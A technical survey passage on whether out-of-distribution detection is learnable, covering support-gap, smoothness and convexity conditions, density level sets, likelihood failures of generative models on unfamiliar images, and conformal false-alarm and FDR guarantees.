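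They turn this example into a "no free lunch" theorem. A domain space shatters a set of points if its domains can divide those points between P and Q in every possible way. If the space shatters arbitrarily large sets, and probability can be moved freely within each support, detection is not uniformly learnable. The converse is false. The domains in the gap construction are unlearnable, but they shatter no set of two points because all the outliers are on one point.

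The obstacle disappears if the ID support has a diameter below a known R, because the balls of radius τ then give a uniform learner. Fang and colleagues had already stated that far-outlier detection is learnable when the whole input space is compact (closed and bounded, in Euclidean space). Garov and Chaudhuri assume a bound only on the ID support, so outliers may be arbitrarily far away.

The number of training inputs depends on how many small cells it takes to cover the support. Divide the support into M cells of diameter at most τ, and let pᵢ be the probability of cell i. One training input in a cell is enough for the detector to accept the whole cell, and n draws all miss cell i with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected missed ID mass is therefore at most

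Σ pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ≤ Σ pᵢ·exp(−n·pᵢ) ≤ M/(e·n),

where e ≈ 2.718. The last step holds because p·exp(−n·p) is largest at p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(e·n).

*The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) states a bound of the same form, but with M as the number of balls of radius τ that cover the space. The argument above needs balls of radius τ/2, because two points in a ball of radius τ can be 2τ apart. Garov and Chaudhuri give a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than on average: the missed mass exceeds ε with probability at most M·exp(−ε·n/M).

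As an illustration (the numbers are not published figures), suppose the ID support is the unit cube and τ = 0.5. In 2 dimensions, a 3-by-3 grid has cells of diameter 0.47, so M = 9, and the bound on the average falls to 1% at about 330 training inputs. In 10 dimensions, each side needs 7 divisions, so M = 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, and the bound falls to 1% only at about 10 billion inputs.

The bound covers the worst P and can be much higher than necessary for a particular one. If P is uniform on the 10-dimensional cube, a ball of radius 0.5 around any point in the cube contains at least 2.4 millionths of the probability, so 2 million training inputs are enough for 1%. But in the worst case, the number of training inputs needed grows exponentially with the dimension. A d-dimensional cube has 2ᵈ corners, all at least 1 apart, and any corner missing from the sample could hold either ID inputs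 or outliers.

M also counts only the cells that the support intersects. If the ID inputs fill a flat unit square inside the 10-dimensional space, 9 cells are again enough. How practical this method is therefore depends less on the number of pixels in an image than on the number of dimensions the ID images occupy.

The method also needs the right τ. A smaller value is safe but can require many more cells. With τ = 0.25, the 10-dimensional cube needs nearly 500 times as many. If τ is too large, the detector can fail badly without any sign of this in the training data. For example, if P is uniform on [0, 1], all outliers are at 1.1 and the user assumes τ = 0.5, a large sample will give a detector that has no false alarms but accepts every outlier.

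### Smooth densities

Outliers may come arbitrarily close to ID inputs if one of the two densities cannot rise too steeply. A density f is Hölder continuous with constants C and γ if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ

for all x and y. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that the supports are disjoint, that C and γ are known, and that either the outlier density or the ID density satisfies this condition. The two cases lead to different algorithms.

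If the outlier density q is smooth, it is zero at every training input and must be small nearby. The algorithm therefore accepts small cells that contain training inputs. For example, suppose the ID support lies in [0, 1], C = 10 and γ = 1, and the algorithm divides the interval into 1,000 cells of width 0.001. Then q is at most 0.01 in every accepted cell, so the detector misses at most 1% of the outliers. By the M/(e·n) bound, about 37,000 training inputs reduce the expected false-alarm rate to 1%. Unlike the earlier procedure, this one accepts a few outliers so that it can accept whole cells.

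If instead the ID density p is smooth, it must be small near outliers, because it is zero where they occur. The algorithm therefore accepts only cells with many training inputs, where p is too high for outliers to be present. Accepting every cell with a training input would be unsafe, because the outliers may all sit on a single point next to the ID support.

With the same numbers, a cell that contains outliers has an ID probability of at most 0.001%. The algorithm flags every cell that holds less than 0.002% of the sample. Garov and Chaudhuri's tail bounds imply that if the sample has about 3 million draws, then with 95% probability the algorithm accepts no cell with outliers and flags no cell with an ID probability above 0.004%. Together, the flagged cells then contain at most 4% of ID inputs. This calculation is also only an illustration, and better density estimates might need fewer draws.

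Detection is non-uniformly learnable under either smoothness condition, and uniformly learnable if the diameter of the ID support also has a known bound. Without the bound, probability can be spread in smooth bumps over arbitrarily many separate intervals, and the no-free-lunch argument applies again.

The ID density has to fall continuously to zero before the outliers begin. Garov and Chaudhuri mention Gaussian, beta and exponential distributions as examples of smooth densities, but not all of these meet the condition. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so no outlier distribution can have a disjoint support. An exponential density jumps from zero to its maximum at the edge of its support, so it is not Hölder continuous on the whole line, and neither is a uniform density.

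### Convex supports

If the ID support is convex, meaning that it contains every straight segment between two of its points, it also contains the convex hull of the training inputs. A detector that accepts only inputs in this hull never accepts an outlier, because the ID and OOD supports are disjoint. On a line, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest training input. The detector's average false-alarm rate is then 2/(n + 1) for uniform P, as in the earlier example, and no higher for any other P. Detection is therefore uniformly learnable in this case, and 199 training inputs are enough for an average false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

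In two dimensions the method can fail however large the sample is. Suppose P spreads 99% of its probability evenly along the edge of a disc and 1% over the interior. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the detector flags at least 99% of ID inputs. No other algorithm can solve the problem either. If a straight cut removed a thin slice of the disc and outliers lay on the missing arc, the sample would probably look the same. As with the half-planes, the learner cannot distinguish a missing piece of the edge from one that has not been sampled yet. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection with convex ID supports is not even non-uniformly learnable in two or more dimensions.

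Requiring P to have a density rules out this example, because the boundary of a convex set has zero volume, so P gives it zero probability. The hull procedure then succeeds non-uniformly. The proof uses the Tukey depth of a point, which is the smallest probability that P gives to any half-space containing it. If a point lies outside the hull, some half-space contains the point but no training input. Once every half-space of probability at least λ contains a training input, the hull must contain all points of depth λ or more. For any P, this takes on the order of d/λ draws in d dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. Every interior point has positive depth, so the false-alarm rate tends to zero as λ does.

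How fast it does so depends on P, even when the support is bounded. Suppose P puts nearly all its probability on tiny discs at the corners of a regular polygon with 10,000 corners, and the remainder on the rest of the polygon. A sample of 1,000 inputs lands in fewer than 10% of the discs, and the hull leaves out nearly all of the others. The same happens with any larger sample if the polygon has enough corners.

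Convexity is also hard to justify for data with several classes. The pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photograph and a ship photograph belongs to neither class, but the convex hull of the data includes it. The assumption is more plausible when the inputs form a single compact group, either in their original form or in the features of a trained network.

### Uniform and non-uniform results

The table lists Garov and Chaudhuri's results. Every result assumes that the supports are disjoint and that the constants τ, C, γ and R are known wherever they apply.

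| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable with bounded ID support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes, with balls of radius τ | No | Yes |
| Hölder-continuous outlier density | Yes, with small cells around the data | No | Yes |
| Hölder-continuous ID density | Yes, with cells of high estimated density | No | Yes |
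| Convex ID support, one dimension | Yes, with the convex hull | Yes | Yes |
| Convex ID support, two or more dimensions | No | No | No |
| Convex ID support and an ID density, two or more dimensions | Yes, with the convex hull | No | No |

### When a non-uniform learner can stop

A non-uniform guarantee is useful only if the algorithm can detect when its sample is large enough. The ball and hull procedures can do this because their only errors are false alarms, which can be measured on fresh ID inputs. For example, if a detector accepts all 300 fresh ID inputs in a test, its false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, though an algorithm that repeats the test must make it stricter each time.

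The test measures the current detector, and predicting how many more inputs that detector will need is harder. Maurer gives estimators for the missing mass of a particular sample, but shows that no estimator of the average missing mass over samples of the same size has an error bound that holds for every distribution.

Under the distance and smoothness conditions, an algorithm can use a preliminary sample to calculate how many more inputs it needs. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm first draws (2/ε)·ln(2/δ) inputs, which is about 300 for ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the smallest ball that is centred on the first input and contains all the others has at least 1 − ε/2 of the ID probability. The algorithm can then treat the support as bounded, which makes the calculation possible. With τ = 0.5 in 2 dimensions, a ball of radius 10 fits in a square of 3,249 cells, and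 about 120,000 inputs bring the expected missed mass within the ball below 1%. The convex hull procedure does not allow such a calculation, so its user can only keep testing.

Other definitions are weaker. Ben-David and colleagues use non-uniform learning, in which the necessary sample size may depend on the unknown target set. They contrast it with consistency, which requires only that the error tend to zero on each problem, however slowly. For learners that must output a set from H, they construct a class of VC dimension 1 that has a consistent learner but no non-uniform one.

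Many users have a fixed dataset and cannot keep drawing samples until a test succeeds. If the dataset is too small, the ball detector still catches every outlier when τ is right, but it may flag 40% of ordinary inputs. Users can measure this false-alarm rate on a held-out set and increase τ until it looks acceptable. But the rate will fall whether or not the larger balls contain outliers, so the improvement is no evidence that the new τ is safe.

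## Density level sets and one-class classification

The distance, smoothness and convexity conditions all assume that outliers never fall inside the ID support. An older statistical approach does without this assumption. It allows a false-alarm rate a, say 5%, and accepts the smallest region that still holds 1 − a of the ID probability. This region is the minimum-volume set:

C(a) = the region C of smallest volume such that P(C) ≥ 1 − a.

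*Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) credits Einmahl and Mason (1992) and Polonik (1997) with the idea of a minimum volume set C(a), the smallest region with probability at least 1 − a under P. When P has a density p with no flat stretches, C(a) is a density level set, the region where p(x) exceeds some threshold t. If it weren't, one could shrink it by replacing a sparse part with a denser part from outside that has the same probability. For a standard normal distribution and a = 0.05, C(a) runs from −1.96 to 1.96. The region below 1.645 also has a probability of 95%, but it is infinitely long.

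### Why the smallest region

Suppose the outliers are uniformly distributed on a bounded region that contains C(a). The fraction of outliers a detector misses is then the volume it accepts divided by the total volume, so accepting the smallest permitted region misses the fewest. This is a special case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. By this lemma, if the inlier density p and the outlier density q are known, the test that flags x when q(x) > k·p(x), with k set so that the false-alarm rate is exactly a, has at least as much power as any other test with a false-alarm rate of at most a. If q is constant, this test flags the inputs where p is low.

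The proof takes two lines. Let f(x) be the probability that this test flags x, and g(x) the probability that a rival test does. Since f is 1 where q > k·p and 0 where q < k·p, the product (f − g)·(q − k·p) is never negative. Integrating it over all x gives

power of f − power of g ≥ k·(a − false-alarm rate of g) ≥ 0.

With standard normal ID inputs and outliers uniform between −10 and 10, accepting only the minimum-volume set, from −1.96 to 1.96, catches 80% of outliers, while accepting everything below 1.645 catches 42%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) uses an example in which the outliers instead follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. The one-sided rule then does better, catching 64% of outliers compared with 52% for the minimum-volume set. Scoring inputs by the density of a normal distribution wrongly centred at −10 also does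 better than using the true density, with an AUC of 0.92 compared with 0.86.

If we measure the size of regions with a reference measure other than volume, the smallest region is optimal against outliers that follow that measure. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that several standard methods implicitly assume uniform outliers, an assumption they regard as a default for users who know nothing about the anomalies.

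In high dimensions, being optimal against uniform outliers is only weak evidence that a detector is good. A ball of diameter 1 fills 79% of the unit square but only 25 billionths of the 20-dimensional unit cube. If the ID inputs fill such a ball in 20 dimensions, a detector could accept a region with 1,000 times the ball's volume and still miss only one uniform outlier in 40,000. The criterion hardly distinguishes a tight region from a loose one, although the loose one may accept every outlier that lies close to the data.

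### Estimating the region from a sample

The simplest estimator first estimates the density and then accepts the inputs where the estimate exceeds t. This is the plug-in method. A kernel density estimate, for example, places a small bump on each training input and averages the bumps. Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, measure the quality of a region G by its excess mass,

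P(G) − t·volume(G).

The true level set has the largest excess mass because it contains exactly the points where p is above t. Any other region's excess mass is smaller by the integral of |p(x) − t| over the points where the two regions disagree. Mistakes at points whose density is close to t therefore reduce the excess mass only slightly.

How fast the shortfall shrinks depends on two properties of the density near the threshold. One is its smoothness β, where β = 1 means roughly that the density changes at a bounded rate. The other is an exponent γ, a condition that Rigollet and Vert credit to Polonik (1995). It requires the points whose density differs from t by less than ε, but not by zero, to have a volume of at most a constant times ε^γ. If the density crosses the threshold with a clear slope, γ is 1. With n training inputs in d dimensions, the expected shortfall is at most a constant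 times

n^(−(1 + γ)β/(2β + d)).

Rigollet and Vert also prove that, when γβ ≤ 1, no estimator has a better rate over the whole class of such densities. For β = γ = 1 the rate is n^(−2/(d + 2)), so reducing the shortfall to a tenth takes about 32 times as many inputs in one dimension, 100 times as many in two and a million times as many in ten. If we instead measure error by the volume of the misclassified region, without discounting points whose density is near the threshold, the same reduction in ten dimensions takes about a trillion times as many inputs, and a logarithmic factor increases this further.

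The density p has to be estimated accurately only where it is close to the threshold t. Elsewhere, the estimate only has to be on the correct side of t. The problem is harder when p is flat and exactly equal to t over a whole region. For example, if p equals 1/2 on the interval from 0 to 1 and t is also 1/2, a tiny error in the estimate can add the entire interval to the estimated level set or remove it. Rigollet and Vert avoid this by shifting the threshold by a small amount that shrinks as the sample size n grows.

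Direct methods skip estimating the density and search a class of candidate regions for the one with the largest excess mass on the sample. Polonik (1995) and Tsybakov (1997) analysed such methods, whose convergence rates depend on the richness of the class and the density near t. According to Rigollet and Vert, local versions have the best possible rate for a family of well-behaved distributions. They are less convenient, though, because a user who wants a particular false-alarm rate may have to repeat the search for many thresholds. For convex level sets, *Cube root weak convergence of empirical estimators of a density level set* (2020) derives the limiting behaviour of three direct estimators, whose errors shrink in proportion to n^(−1/3).

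Scott and Nowak (2006) fixed the probability instead of the threshold and proved guarantees for finite samples. In the simplest case there are N candidate regions. The algorithm picks the smallest one that contains at least a fraction 1 − a − φ of the sample, where

φ = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's sample share is close enough to its true probability that the chosen region is no larger than the smallest candidate with a true probability of 1 − a and has a false-alarm rate of at most a + 2φ. With a million candidates, 100,000 inputs, δ = 0.05 and a = 0.05, the false-alarm rate is at most 6.9%. For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces ln N. The guarantee holds for any p.

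The sample size needed depends on the dimension d through the choice of candidate regions. Boxes with sides parallel to the axes have a VC dimension of 2d, so a moderate sample is enough to choose among them, but the best box may be far larger than C(a). To approximate regions of any shape, the candidates could instead be all unions of cells in a grid with 10 divisions per side. There are 2^(10^d) such unions, so the sample has to be much larger than 10^d.

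### Turning the problem into classification

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) reduced level-set estimation to ordinary classification. We draw artificial points from the reference measure, label them "outlier", label the training inputs "ID" and train a classifier to tell the two apart. If ID inputs make up a share s of the combined data and the artificial points have density u, the best classifier accepts x when

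p(x)/u(x) > (1 − s)/s.

This is a density level set relative to u, and any classifier's excess error equals s times its shortfall in excess mass. Because the artificial points supply the second class missing from the training data, PAC theory again applies to any hypothesis class of finite VC dimension. However, the guarantee covers only outliers that resemble the artificial points. In the 20-dimensional example, 10,000 uniform points would almost certainly all miss the ball, so they would be of little use in locating its boundary.

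The one-class support vector machine (SVM), which Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in 1999, needs no artificial points. Ruff and colleagues explain the motive for such methods: estimating a density amounts to estimating every level set at once, when the detector needs only one. With a Gaussian kernel, the SVM gives an input x the score

s(x) = Σ αᵢ·exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/(2σ²)),

where the sum runs over the n training inputs xᵢ, and it flags x if s(x) is below a threshold ρ. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and each lies between 0 and 1/(νn), where the user chooses ν between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that minimize the average score of the training inputs, weighted by the same αᵢ. This moves weight away from crowded areas and towards inputs near the edge of the data.

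The ν-property states that ν is an upper bound on the fraction of training inputs the detector flags and a lower bound on the fraction that determine its score. At the optimum, every training input with a score below ρ has the maximum weight 1/(νn), and every input with a score above ρ has weight zero. Since the weights add up to 1, at most νn inputs can have the maximum weight, and at least νn must have nonzero weight. With 1,000 training inputs and ν = 0.05, the detector flags at most 50 of them, and at least 50 determine its score. At ν = 1, all the weights are equal, and the score is a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. The ν-property applies only to the training inputs, so calibrating the false-alarm rate on new inputs requires a separate ID sample.

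Vert and Vert (2006) proved that the one-class SVM is a consistent estimator of a density level set. As the number of inputs n grows, the kernel width σ must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that each kernel still covers many inputs. In d dimensions, a kernel covers a volume proportional to σ^d, so the number of inputs needed grows quickly with d.

### How a change of coordinates reorders densities

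These methods all estimate level sets of the density p. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue that these sets do not define outliers even when p is known exactly, because the sets depend on how we represent the inputs.

Suppose the inputs are discs whose radius x has density 2x between 0 and 1. Small discs are rarest, and with a = 0.05 the minimum-volume set leaves out those with a radius below 0.22. Someone else might record x², which is proportional to the area. A change from x to f(x) divides the density by the rate at which f stretches the line:

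density of f(x) = p(x)/|f′(x)|.

For f(x) = x² this gives 2x/(2x) = 1, so the density is uniform and no disc is more unusual than another. For f(x) = x⁴ it gives 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), which is highest near 0. A detector with the same 5% false-alarm rate would then accept the small discs and flag those with a radius above 0.975, even though the discs and their probabilities have not changed.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that if P has a positive density on a convex set, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, a continuous and invertible change of coordinates can make each point's new density equal its score. The change only has to stretch one coordinate by the ratio of the old density to the desired one. Even if the distribution must be a familiar one, such as a standard normal, a change of coordinates in two or more dimensions can swap the densities of any two chosen points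 while leaving the distribution as a whole the same.

Ordinary data formats can cause the same problem. In one of the paper's examples, about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. A person would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies, but white and black pixels both have a density of about 0.001, because the white ones lie in a colour region of volume 1 and the black ones in a region of volume 1,000. Only a few pixels of a particular dark grey have a lower density.

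The Neyman–Pearson lemma holds in all coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides p and q by the same factor and leaves q/p unchanged. But a distribution that is uniform in one coordinate is generally not uniform in another. Outliers uniform in x include many small discs compared with the ID inputs, while outliers uniform in x⁴ are mostly large discs. Thresholding the density in a chosen set of coordinates therefore implicitly assumes an outlier distribution. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating that assumption, for instance by scoring inputs with a ratio of two densities, though this still requires a guess about the outliers.

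Zhang and colleagues reply that inputs outside the ID support have zero density in every coordinate system, so no change of coordinates can rank them above ID inputs. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that supports are disjoint in practice, since any Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere. This is correct, but when there is very little noise, the density far from the data is tiny, and only an extreme change of coordinates could raise it above the density of typical ID inputs.

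### High likelihoods for unfamiliar images

In 2018, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found a surprising failure in deep generative models, which had seemed to offer the density estimates for images that older methods could not provide. For *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, they trained Glow, a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps images to points with a standard normal distribution, so the change-of-coordinates formula gives the exact density it assigns to any image.

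They reported results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

| Training data | ID test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

Since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, the first difference amounts to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave images of house numbers a geometric mean density about 2^3300 times that of new images like its training data. A detector that flags low likelihoods does worse than chance on these pairs.

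The effect also appeared in PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. It persisted throughout training and when the researchers averaged five models. It was not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed part of this to pixel variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the values vary less in the house-number images. An approximate calculation shows that a simplified flow that stretches space equally everywhere should assign a higher likelihood to the dataset with the smaller variance, whatever the flow's parameters. Consistent with this, making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raised their likelihood.

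### Typical sets or estimation error

In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the problem might be the detection rule rather than the likelihoods. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, yet nearly all draws lie between 53 and 58 units from it, since the typical distance is about √3072, or 55. An input near the centre therefore has a very high likelihood but is almost impossible to draw. The paper instead tests whether inputs belong to the typical set, where the log-likelihood is close to its average. It flags a batch of inputs if their average log-likelihood is too far above or below that of the training data. This detected several of the difficult dataset pairs, but results for the same pair varied drastically between models.

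The minimum-volume set for this normal distribution with a = 0.01 is a ball of radius about 57. The part within 53 units of the centre makes up roughly 10⁻⁹⁷ of the ball's volume, so flagging it too would add almost nothing to the power against uniform outliers. But if outliers concentrate near the centre, a test that flags only points outside the ball misses all of them. The typicality test thus implicitly assumes a different outlier distribution, and its result also depends on the coordinates. When Le Lan and Dinh change coordinates so that the density is uniform, every input has the same log-likelihood and the test accepts everything.

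Zhang and colleagues object that preferring the typical set is arbitrary. For long strings of independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 75%, the typical set consists of strings with about 75% ones. It excludes the string of all ones, although that is the most probable string. Replacing one typical string with the all-ones string gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher probability, so size and probability alone give no reason to call the all-ones string an outlier.

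They also reject the premise that house numbers have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. One would not expect even an infinite sample from it to include a house number, which suggests that the two distributions have disjoint supports and that the model is wrong. They concede that this can't be tested.

A density model with a very small error can still rank every outlier above every ID image. Suppose P is uniform on a million ID images and there are 10,000 outliers. If a model moves 1% of the probability from the ID images to the outliers and divides it equally among them, each outlier has a probability of 1 in a million and each ID image has slightly less. The model would almost never generate an outlier, and its average negative log-likelihood on ID images would rise by only about 0.01, from 13.82 to 13.83. With 100 outliers, moving 0.01% is enough, and the rise is about 0.0001.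 Smooth images may be outliers of this kind, because there are far fewer of them than textured images.

This explanation fits the finding in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and general image transformations that are not specific to the training set. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ model to give known outliers low likelihoods, and its likelihoods on ID images remained high. Suitable models therefore exist, but Zhang and colleagues used the outliers to train this one. Garov and Chaudhuri showed with their gap construction that disjoint supports do not guarantee that an algorithm can find such a model from ID data alone.

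The two explanations are hard to separate by experiment because nobody knows the true density of natural images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that some energy-based models do give these outliers lower likelihoods, but that the densities they assign far from the training data can be inaccurate. Detecting the outliers is therefore not evidence that a model's densities in those regions are correct.

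Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution, so that the true density was known. They then partly trained a second model on 40,000 samples from the first. The second model fitted those samples worse than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but separated them better from photographs of celebrities (an AUC of 0.98 against 0.96). The paper presents this as an odd consequence of overlapping supports. The Neyman–Pearson lemma also gives reason to expect it, since the true density is generally not the best score against a particular outlier distribution.

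### Recent work on likelihoods

Newer results add to the evidence that a better density model is not necessarily a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* fits a normal distribution to each class, then worsens the fit by replacing the estimated covariances step by step with the identity matrix. Detection improves at every step. A diffusion transformer, a much more powerful generative model, can fail badly at the same task. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) finds that partly trained flows detect outliers as well as fully trained ones, and usually better, especially when the outliers' content clearly differs from that of the ID images.

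Changing the representation can help more than changing the model. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) estimated likelihoods with a diffusion model in the feature space of a pretrained encoder, and likelihood performed about as well as the leading detection methods. They conclude that the problem lies in pixel space rather than in likelihood itself. A more cautious reading, suggested by Le Lan and Dinh's argument, is that the encoder supplies coordinates that suit the benchmark's outliers. Likelihood's failures also seem to depend on the type of data, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why they are rare in tabular data.

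*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) keeps the flow but perturbs each input before scoring it. It perturbs inputs more strongly when they are less similar to a stored set of ID examples. This restores the expected order of likelihoods, even when the flow receives only noise in place of the image. In that case, the information about outliers must come from the comparison with the stored examples.

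Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, find that the flow maps outliers to noise that is highly unusual for a standard normal distribution in ways the likelihood does not capture. For instance, a point can be at a typical distance from the centre while its coordinates follow a visible pattern. Their method tests the coordinates of a single mapped image for such departures. It needs no outliers for training and avoids the preference for simple images. Because it still computes a score from one input, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues on scores at chance level applies to it.

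## Guarantees on false alarms alone

We can control how often a detector flags ID images by mistake, even if its density model assigns higher density to unfamiliar images than to ID ones. This false-alarm rate depends only on the detector and the ID distribution P, not on the outliers, so we can estimate it from fresh ID inputs for any score and any P.

### The conformal p-value

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use conformal inference, a family of methods that compare a new input with held-out data. They split the ID data in two, train a score s on one part and keep the other part, n inputs, as a calibration set. If low scores mean "unusual", the conformal p-value of a new input x is

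p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at most s(x)) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ a. With 99 calibration inputs and a = 0.05, it flags x if at most four of them score as low as x or lower.

If x comes from P, the calibration inputs and x are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Without ties, s(x) is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, and p(x) is equally likely to be any of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1. The probability that p(x) ≤ a is then at most a. Ties can only raise p(x), so the bound still holds with them. In the example, five of the 100 possible ranks lead to a flag, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%. The proof holds for every n, even if the score is poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

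The guarantee requires the score to treat a new input x and the calibration inputs alike, so the calibration inputs must be separate from the training data. Suppose the score is based on the distance to the nearest training input. If the calibration inputs were also training inputs, each would have a distance of zero. Every new input would then look more unusual than all of them, and the detector would flag everything.

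### The calibration set in hand

The 5% in this guarantee is an average over both calibration sets and test inputs. A developer usually has only one calibration set, and the false-alarm rate of the detector built from it can differ from 5%. For a continuous score, this rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where k is (n + 1)·a rounded down. With 99 calibration inputs and a = 0.05, the rate is above 5% for 44% of calibration sets and above 8% for about 9% of them. With 9,999 calibration inputs, it is between 4.5% and 5.5% for about 98% of calibration sets.

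*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) shows how to choose a threshold from a calibration set. Neyman–Pearson classification limits one kind of error and, within that limit, tries to make the other as small as possible. Applied to outliers, the method flags inputs that score below the k-th lowest calibration score. It chooses k so that the false-alarm rate exceeds a with probability at most δ over the draw of the calibration set.

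To find k, let c be the score that ID inputs fall below with probability a. The false-alarm rate exceeds a only if the threshold is above c, which happens only if fewer than k calibration scores fall below c. Each calibration score does so independently with probability a, so for a continuous score

Pr[false-alarm rate > a] = Σ C(n, j)·a^j·(1 − a)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n inputs. The user takes the largest k for which this sum is at most δ.

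The most cautious choice is k = 1, which flags only inputs that score below the whole calibration set. The sum is then (1 − a)^n, the probability that all n calibration scores fall above the lowest fraction a of the distribution. For a = δ = 0.05, this probability is 0.95^58 ≈ 0.051 with n = 58 and 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048 with n = 59. Certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 59 calibration inputs. A limit of 1% takes 299, by the same calculation as in the earlier test with 300 fresh ID inputs.

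This confidence reduces the detector's power somewhat. With 59 calibration inputs, the average false-alarm rate is only 1/60, or 1.7%, so the detector flags fewer inputs than the user would have allowed. With 99 inputs, the threshold is the second lowest score, whereas the conformal p-value uses the fifth lowest. With 1,000 inputs, the threshold is the 39th lowest score and the average rate is 3.9%.

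Tong and colleagues compared their method with the common practice of choosing a threshold that flags at most 5% of the ID sample. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the common practice kept the true error rate below 5% only about half the time, and cross-validation did no better.

The guarantee for the order-statistic threshold holds for only one value of a, fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues correct the p-values so that, with probability 1 − δ, the guarantee holds for all values of a simultaneously. Users can then choose the threshold after looking at the scores. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 0.1, one of their corrections raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, and it raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

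### Many tests at once

Even when a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate, most of its flags can be wrong. If 100 of 10,000 test inputs are outliers and the detector catches them all, it also flags about 495 ID inputs, so 83% of its flags are wrong. Users who have to investigate every flag may prefer to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged, counted as zero when the detector flags nothing.

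The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure of 1995 is the standard way to keep the FDR at or below b. Given m test inputs, it finds the largest k for which the k lowest p-values are all at most b·k/m, and flags those k inputs. Suppose m = 1,000, b = 0.1 and k = 50, so the flagged inputs all have p-values of at most 0.005. At most 1,000 of the inputs are ID, so we expect at most five ID inputs to have p-values that low, which is 10% of the 50 flags.

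Conformal p-values complicate this because they all depend on the same calibration set. If its scores happen to be high, every test input gets a lower p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive in a way that still lets the procedure keep the FDR at or below b, on average over calibration sets. Some other methods fail, such as Fisher's combination test, which pools the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers and assumes that they are independent. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, its nominal 5% error rate is actually about 20.5% in large samples.

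A small calibration set can also make it impossible to flag anything. No conformal p-value is below 1/(n + 1), so flagging k inputs requires

n + 1 ≥ m/(b·k).

*Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) gives an example with 200 tests, ten real outliers and b = 0.1, where the calibration set needs at least 199 inputs. If only one of the 200 were an outlier, the calibration set would need at least 1,999 inputs, however extreme that outlier was.

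### Valid tests without power

None of these guarantees covers how many outliers the detector will catch. A score that ignores the input and returns a random number still gives valid p-values, but it flags outliers only as often as it flags in-distribution inputs. The chance-level result of Zhang and colleagues shows that even a carefully designed score does no better than this against some outlier distribution. A score can also do worse than chance, as the Glow model's likelihoods do when the outliers are images of house numbers.

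Bates and colleagues ran an isolation forest, which scores inputs by how easily random splits separate them from the rest, on seven benchmark datasets. One tenth of the test inputs were outliers, and the permitted FDR was 20%. The last column shows the power after correcting for the particular calibration set used.

| Dataset | Average FDR | Average power | Power after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
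| ALOI | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
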